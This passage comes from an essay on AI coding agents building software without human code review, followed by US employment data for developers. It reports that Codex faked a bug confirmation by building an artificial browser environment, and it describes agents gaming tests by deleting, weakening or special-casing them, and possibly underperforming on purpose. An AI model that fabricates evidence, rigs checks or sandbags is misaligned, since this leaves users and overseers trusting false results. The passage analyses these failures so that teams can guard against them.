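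The rule is harder to use when nobody has foreseen the failure. A refund feature that overwrites old payments seems easy to check and replace until the accountant asks for the missing records. People need some technical knowledge to estimate how hard code will be to check and replace, even if they then decide they don't need to read it.

Osmani also describes a viral post by an engineer at a big company who spent the first two weeks of a new job pressing enter on code nobody read. Osmani takes the post as an example of a company that stopped reading code before building anything to replace that reading.

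### A product built almost without reading

The most detailed case comes from *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers, a professor of software engineering, spent 12 weeks using Claude to build a service that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities, for example by adding descriptions of images for people who can't see them. He inspected almost none of the code, to find out whether he could maintain quality without reading it.

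The product grew by about 5,000 lines a day to 420,000 lines. The supporting tests, automatic checks, documentation and tools for the agents came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many. They included 577 checks written specifically for the project and more than 13,000 test methods in one of its languages. The project cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the professor's salary.

He concentrated on the agents' failures. When something went wrong, he decided whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If a rule was missing, he either added a check to detect the problem or changed the design so that it couldn't happen again. For instance, agents kept breaking conventions that he knew but had never told them about, so he built a tool that looked up the rules for the files an agent was about to change and put them in its instructions.

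In the payment service, an engineer taking this approach would respond to one double refund by preventing any part of the program from contacting the bank without a permanent reference. That would also protect features nobody had thought of yet. But the engineer has to recognise that the double refund belongs to a wider class of failures, much as Naur's programmers noticed similarities between features.

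The professor had 16 years of experience in industry and research, and had written about 100,000 lines of code before AI tools arrived. Davis and colleagues say his supervision depended on that knowledge, so he wasn't a "user with taste" in the strict sense. He stopped reading lines of code but kept making technical decisions about the program's structure and testing. The case is good evidence that an expert can stop reading code, but it doesn't show how well someone without his background would do.

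Agents may learn to do some of this too. Claude didn't suggest such rules at first, but began to propose plausible ones as the project accumulated examples. When the professor applied the lessons to two smaller projects, he made faster progress at the start, though new kinds of failure still appeared.

The method let through faulty work whenever it produced no sign of failure. Some users reported documents that passed standard accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning. A blind student could receive a file with a description for every image and still not learn what a graph showed. The professor responded by building stricter checks based on the accessibility standard. He could do so only because a user had noticed the problem and complained. Davis and colleagues don't report how many such faults remain.

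### Rewrites: the old program supplies the answers

Outcomes are easier to judge when a team is copying a program that already works. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused memory leaks, mostly small ones, and occasional crashes. The language Rust rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

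Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One would write a change, and at least two others, which saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, would look for reasons it was wrong. Bun's existing tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. On Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on every platform.

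He didn't read the million added lines, but he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. While the agents worked, he read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He had also written the first version of Bun by hand, and that version too began as a translation of another program.

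Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He would never have approved spending that much of their time, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old program. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, and the team had repaired all 19.

Two of the 19 show when reading might have helped. In one, a line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust left this kind of check out of the released version, so the file never reached the list. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost the same, so a careful reader could easily have missed the difference, and the program worked in the version developers used for testing.

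In the other, an agent had set a memory limit to a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary value stayed, and Bun could handle only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. Neither the AI reviewers nor the tests caught the mistake, though an engineer reading the file might well have questioned the comment.

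Copying a program also copies its faults. Claude translated an old mistake in the same part of Bun, and the mistake then became easier to trigger. If agents rewrote the payment service and tested it against the old version, a second refund after a lost reply would count as correct because the old version issues one too.

GitHub moved more cautiously when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of code. The team replaced the old program piece by piece in 128 pull requests, using automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

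*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes GitHub's Stephen Toub, who wrote that a single developer did most of a job that would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Meanwhile, the rest of the team kept adding features to the same software.

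People reviewed the changes in GitHub's project, so it doesn't show that reading code is unnecessary. But the average pull request contained more than 6,000 lines, and a reviewer would have had to read nearly 8,000 lines a day to cover everything. Reviewers probably read some parts closely and relied on tests for others. Replacing the program in pieces also reduced the second of Osmani's drawbacks, since one piece is easier to undo than a whole new program.

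### A chip company that skipped routine review

Before coding agents existed, the processor designer Centaur decided that it could do without routine review. Dan Luu, who spent the first decade of his career there, describes its methods in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). Colleagues reviewed each other's work only when someone wanted a second opinion on something tricky, yet the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

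Centaur relied on testing instead. When Luu left in 2013, the company had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and around 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. About 80% of the machines generated new tests at random, and the rest repeated tests that had found bugs before. Luu estimates that testing took up 55% of the company's effort, including the periods when everyone stopped adding features to look for bugs.

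An engineer could test refunds the same way. A program would generate thousands of random sequences of payments, refunds, refusals and lost replies, and check after each one that no customer had been refunded more than they paid. In the real service, one in 10,000 replies might be lost, but the test could drop every third reply and find the double refund within seconds. This would work without anyone reading the code, provided someone thought to include lost replies. To find the fault with the 24-hour limit, the engineer would also need a simulated bank that deleted references after a day.

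Luu thinks agents are still weak at testing. When asked to write a random tester, they usually find real bugs within minutes, but he says they leave out basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. As of June 2026, he hadn't found a way for agents to keep improving their own tests without feedback from people or from real use. With that feedback, he is comfortable shipping large amounts of code that nobody has reviewed.

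Centaur's record shows that a company can do without having a second person read the code. Its designers still wrote and understood their own work, though, so the record doesn't show that a company can do without anyone understanding the code. A processor also has to follow a detailed published description of what each instruction does, while a refund feature may start from a single sentence. Luu has heard many versions of the objection that software is different, but he says he has since tried the method on every kind of software people told him it wouldn't work for, and that it worked each time.

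### A convincing video of a bug that never happened

Luu also describes a failure that someone who judged only by results could easily have missed. In mid-2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had broken part of a user interface. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed the answer with a test. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards, as he would have expected.

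Something about it felt wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand. He found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. The model is now more than a year old, but the case shows that an agent can fake evidence as well as get the answer wrong. Luu now has separate agents examine the video and the code that made it, which he says reduces false reports.

Larger failures are harder to interpret. Davis and colleagues cite press reports that linked outages at Amazon in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. An engineer may have read every line of an AI-assisted change, so the outages aren't evidence against leaving code unread unless we know how Amazon checked the changes.

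### When good results mislead

The user with taste depends on results being a reliable sign of quality. Agents can make results misleading by gaming their tests. An agent that can't properly pass a test might delete it, weaken it, or write code that gives the right answer only for the test's own inputs.

Suppose an agent builds 100 features, of which 80 work, and the tests catch 18 of the 20 faulty ones. Then 82 features pass, and about 2% of those are faulty. Now suppose the agent rigs the tests for ten of the faulty features, and the other tests catch nine of the remaining ten. Someone who sees only the test results would think the agent had improved, because 91 features pass, but about 12% of those are faulty.

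Even if an agent rigged its tests in only 1% of tasks, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a week would get about ten rigged results each week.

Teams can make cheating harder without reading all the code. They can keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them, or have a different model write the tests. Bun's rewrite was fairly well protected, since the tests existed before the agents started and Sumner made sure that nobody had skipped or deleted any. A new feature has no earlier tests, so if one agent writes both the refund code and its tests, 38 passing tests may be weak evidence that the code works.

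An agent could also do worse work than it is capable of without cheating on any test. A user who got a poor result wouldn't know whether the task was hard or the agent hadn't tried. She could compare its performance on similar tasks, but most users have only the one they need done. Reading the finished code might not help either, since it wouldn't show a better solution that the agent had dropped.

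### What chosen cases can't show

A single success disproves the claim that nobody can build a large, useful program without reading most of its code, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. People who spend $165,000 on a rewrite and then throw it away have less reason to write about it. If ten teams tried and only the two that succeeded published, readers would see two successes and no failures.

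Most of these accounts also come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic sells the model that rewrote Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. The professor helped analyse his own project, although he kept notes at the time and a colleague independently checked a sample of them.

The people in charge were also unusually skilled. Sumner knew Bun better than anyone, and the professor had studied software failures for years. We can't tell from their projects how much of the success came from the agents and how much from what these people already knew. A fairer test would give experts and beginners the same agents and the same goal, and hide the code from both groups.

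The accounts are also very recent. Sumner published his account eight weeks after the merge, and the professor's study covers 12 weeks. In Naur's example, the compiler's original structure was still visible after about ten years, but other programmers' additions had made it ineffective. Agents change programs much faster than people did, so similar damage might appear within months, though better agents might also repair it before anyone notices. There is also no long record of the case that matters most for the forecast, in which someone with good product taste and no engineering background runs a payment service for several years without reading its code.

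## Employment records: jobs, hiring and layoffs

Employers have to decide how many engineers to hire before long-term studies are finished, and in the United States those decisions show up in official statistics, payroll records and job advertisements. As of autumn 2026, the number of developers was growing slowly and advertised jobs had partly recovered from a slump, but companies were hiring far fewer beginners.

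### Slow growth and a partial recovery

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in 2025. Its 2024 figure, which appears in O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, was 1,693,800. That is growth of about 1.4%, though revisions to the estimates may account for some of it. CompTIA (2026), an industry association that counts tech workers much more broadly, estimates that their number fell by 0.3% in 2025, to 9.6 million, and forecasts growth of 1.9% for 2026.

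The bureau now expects the number of developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, down from its earlier projection of 16% between 2024 and 2034. It projects about 69,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it previously projected for 2034. Even so, 10% is more than three times the growth it expects for all occupations. The bureau bases its projection partly on the new software that AI and robotics will need, so the projection isn't independent evidence of how agents affect jobs.

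Job advertisements respond faster than headcounts. According to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US advertisements for developers rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs were at about theirs. The timing doesn't show that agents caused the rise, and a company may advertise a job without filling it. But the rise counts against the prediction that agents would immediately reduce demand for developers.

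### How many coders would there have been without AI?

Even if the number of programmers is growing, it might have grown faster without AI. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, estimated the difference in *AI and Coder Employment*. They define "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, web developers and database administrators. There are about 5.7 million of them. In a monthly household survey, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 1% a year from then until January 2026.

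Some of that slowdown may have nothing to do with coding. A bank that stops growing hires fewer programmers and fewer accountants. Crane and Soto therefore built a counterfactual in which coders keep a constant share of the jobs in each industry. They weighted the growth of all other jobs in each industry by the share of coders who worked there.

Suppose 60% of coders work for software companies and 40% for banks. If other jobs grow by 5% at the software companies and shrink by 1% at the banks, the counterfactual growth for coders is 0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 1%, or 2.6%. If coder employment actually grows by 1%, something specific to coders has lowered their growth by 1.6 percentage points.

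Actual coder employment was already falling behind the counterfactual by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, and fell behind by about 4.2 points a year afterwards. The study's main result is the difference, a slowdown of about 3 points a year. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto stress that this doesn't mean AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, since many would-be coders will have found other work.

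The method gives sensible results for earlier technologies. It shows that the number of bank tellers stayed flat after cash machines arrived only because banking grew. Most of the occupations least exposed to AI showed no similar slowdown after 2022.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Crane and Soto halved their group of coders, leaving mainly software developers and programmers, the slowdown shrank to 1.2 points and was barely distinguishable from chance. When they also left out 2022 and 2023, the slowdown became a speed-up. The household survey also disagrees with company payrolls. Crane and Soto's estimates imply that other jobs in coder-intensive industries grew by nearly 6% a year after ChatGPT's release, but payroll figures show total employment in a similar group of industries falling by about 1% a year. If the payroll figures are more accurate, more of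 the slowdown came from the industries and less from anything specific to coders.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method can't capture self-employment. Crane and Soto scale their survey figures to match a count of company payroll jobs, which excludes the self-employed. A developer who quits to sell her own app may also describe herself as a chief executive, and so drop out of the count of coders while writing more software than before. Crane and Soto don't discuss the self-employed, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown this explains.

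### Fewer beginners, without dismissals

Payroll records show more clearly that the shortfall is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll provider ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. The exposed group therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if it had grown as fast as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

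The 19% figure covers many occupations, including customer service. For software developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines in employment among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

The decline came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people losing their jobs. Reduced hiring can shrink an age group quickly. Suppose a company employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year, ten of them turn 26 and leave the group but stay at the company. If the company hires ten 22-year-olds a year, the group stays at 40. If it hires only five a year, the group falls to 20 in four years without any dismissals.

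Narayanan and Kapoor explain that companies prefer natural turnover to layoffs because layoffs require severance pay, damage morale, and lose people who know the systems that agents work on, while turnover reduces headcount by as much within a few years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers, of which growth accounts for only about 18,500. The rest, equal to 4.6% of the current workforce, replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers replaced none of them, the occupation would shrink by more than a third in ten years without any layoffs.

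Neither study found that pay had fallen. Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though hiring fewer juniors raises the average and could hide a fall. The payroll study found that employers had changed the number of jobs but not base pay, which excludes the bonuses and company shares that make up much of some engineers' income. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. "Computer programmer", the separate occupation closest to pure execution, paid $100,390 and has been shrinking for two decades. So employers had begun to pay less for coding alone well before agents existed, but still paid a large premium for the wider job.

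The 19% is a comparison between groups, and the researchers say it doesn't measure AI's effect. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs predates ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their earlier headline figures, 13% and then 16%, adjusted for changes in each company's overall hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) explains that after the researchers improved the data, those adjusted estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They now lead with the simpler comparison, which is easier to understand but rules out fewer other explanations.

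### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Software companies had a difficult 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. US interest rates began to rise that March, which made it more expensive to pay engineers for products that might not earn money for years. Crane and Soto's counterfactual removes this effect if companies under pressure cut coders and other staff in proportion, but not if they cancel new products and lay off the coders while keeping their accountants.

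In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to critics that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. Rates may still hold down hiring overall. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weakness to high interest rates and inflation.

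Many technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that this partly explained the weak hiring of 2025. Crane and Soto's evidence supports her explanation. Employment in coder-intensive industries surged and then stalled, ending up about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. Job advertisements for developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, before companies had coding agents.

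Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for why coders lost ground to colleagues in the same industry, unless companies over-hired coders in particular. It also doesn't easily explain the widening gap between young workers in exposed occupations and their peers. By November 2022, these workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and the gap has grown since.

A change in tax law affected developers more directly. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, including most developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it all in the year they paid. Crane and Soto found conflicting research on whether this reduced spending. Their own result also holds in industries that employ few coders, where the change should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025,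 so tax may have contributed to both the slump in advertisements and the recovery.

Offshoring is the hardest explanation to rule out. If a bank in Ohio replaces an American developer with one in Poland, US figures change the same way as if an agent had replaced her. Crane and Soto leave the question open. In one of their historical examples, their method detects that data-entry clerks lost jobs for reasons specific to their occupation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the internet or cheaper clerks abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their main patterns broadly remain when they consider outsourcing.

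The timing, though, is similar in both studies. Crane and Soto's gap widens significantly only in mid-2024. With the fullest set of controls, the declines for young workers in the payroll data also become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to other causes. In 2024 developers had autocomplete and chat assistants, but hardly any had agents. If AI caused the slowdown, the slowdown began with tools much weaker than today's or with managers' expectations of later tools.

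### Layoffs and "AI washing"

Several software companies have said, or let others say, that AI allowed them to lay off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases from 2026 and concluded that they were "AI washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI.

In February, Block, the company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a large raise to leave, said she had seen little gain in productivity.

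In April, Snap cut about 1,000 jobs, and its chief executive also gave AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and the company had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in the augmented-reality division, across various roles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if agents had made programmers unnecessary, Snap would have cut programmers throughout the company.

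Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May, at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two, but the chief executive said AI had nothing to do with the cuts, which targeted management layers and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

The evidence is strongest for Intuit and weakest for Block. A company can be short of money and also able to manage with fewer engineers. Employees' impressions aren't conclusive either, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

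Since March 2025, New York State has required companies filing a legally required notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. By late May 2026 only one, the coffee company Nespresso, had done so. The 46 workers it laid off were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people laid off in the state over that period. Companies may under-report, because ticking the box could bring bad publicity and leaving it blank apparently has no consequences. But the same companies' executives sometimes boast to investors about AI, so the state, investors or both are probably getting a misleading account. The notices also don't cover cuts in graduate hiring, which seems to be the main way employers are adjusting.

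A *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, suggests another explanation. 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as further evidence that the story of AI-driven layoffs is misleading. It shows that most of these cuts weren't based on proven results. But cutting jobs in anticipation of AI is different from using AI as a false excuse. If a manager dismisses ten engineers because she expects agents to replace them, ten people have lost their jobs because of AI, even if the agents turn out to be useless. If the agents disappoint, she will need engineers again, whereas a company that used AI as an excuse will have no reason to rehire. If the agents improve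 as fast as she hoped, she won't rehire anyone.

The evidence since June, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, concerns hiring more than layoffs. In September, Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) noted that neither Alphabet nor Meta had announced a mass layoff of junior engineers that year. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effects. But the article also describes a collapse in entry-level hiring, which gives less support to their optimism about demand.

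### Why companies want seniors

Twelve of the largest technology companies hired about 65% fewer graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, according to figures from the venture investor SignalFire, reported by Startup Fortune. In the Seldo forecast, Voss cites SignalFire for a 75% fall at early-stage start-ups. Engineers' share of all hiring rose from 46% to 55%, but companies were hiring fewer people overall. If total hiring fell by more than about 16%, they hired fewer engineers despite the larger share.

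Senior jobs also accounted for most of the recovery in developer advertisements, with 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab. That leaves at most 29% for junior and mid-level jobs combined. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, including some of the senior jobs. We can't tell how much faster demand for seniors grew without knowing how many advertisements were for them to begin with.

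Beginners are struggling outside software too. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. A weak job market hurts people without experience most, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why AI would add to the problem. In their data, young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on written, standardised knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. This is close to Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, and models learn most easily from what people have written down. In Voss's account, companies hired juniors to turn well-specified requests into mediocre code, which a senior then corrected, and after about ten years of this work the junior became a senior. Agents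 now turn those requests into code for much less money.

### Why nobody wants to pay for training

A company that values senior engineers may still have good reason not to train more of them. Suppose a junior costs $120,000 a year to employ and takes up $30,000 worth of her seniors' time each year. Before agents, her routine work was worth $140,000 a year. An agent can now do that work for $20,000, so no employer will value it at more than that.

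| Over three years of training | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Seniors' time | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Value of her routine work | $420,000 | $60,000 |
| Net cost to the company | $30,000 | $390,000 |

Suppose that, once trained, she is worth $40,000 a year more to her employer than it pays her, and she stays another three years before a competitor hires her. The company gets back $120,000. Training her would have made the company a $90,000 profit before agents, but now it would lose $270,000, so it does better to hire an engineer someone else has trained.

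If she works for 30 years after her training, though, her employers across the industry gain a total of $1.2 million, about three times what the training cost. But most of that goes to companies that didn't pay for her training. If every company leaves training to the others and expects to hire experienced engineers from them, no new engineers get trained.

The junior could pay for her own training by accepting a lower salary, but the company would break even only if she worked for about $30,000 a year. Few graduates could afford that, which may be one reason employers have cut junior jobs instead of junior pay. A shortage of seniors would eventually raise their salaries and make training more attractive, but if judgement takes ten years to develop, the new seniors would arrive ten years after the shortage began.

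These figures are invented. They assume that a junior's judgement stays valuable for 30 years, and they leave out the possibility that a junior with an agent does more valuable work from her first day. At $40,000 a year, the industry needs almost ten years to recover $390,000. If agents match experienced engineers within five years, there will be no shortage, and the companies that stopped training juniors will have been right. But if agents take twenty years, companies will need experienced engineers they never trained. An employer that stops hiring juniors is therefore relying on agents improving quickly, even if it is only trying to save money this year.

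### Records of older agents

Most of these records cover a period when the best agents were less capable than they are now. Crane and Soto's data end in January 2026 and the payroll data in June, but the time horizon of the best agents increased several-fold between January and November. Companies set hiring budgets months in advance and take even longer to reorganise, so the newest agents may not affect employment figures until 2027 or later.

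The records are good evidence against the forecast that employers would dismiss most engineers as soon as agents wrote most of the code. By early 2026, agents were writing most of the code at the companies that adopted them fastest, and Anthropic was still adding staff in October.

Employment records are much less useful for predicting what will happen when agents can do more of the job. A steady number of engineers could mean that agents have saved little time, or that they have saved a lot and growing demand for software has so far made up for it. A count of jobs can't show which is true, and in the second case engineers will start to lose their jobs once demand stops keeping up.
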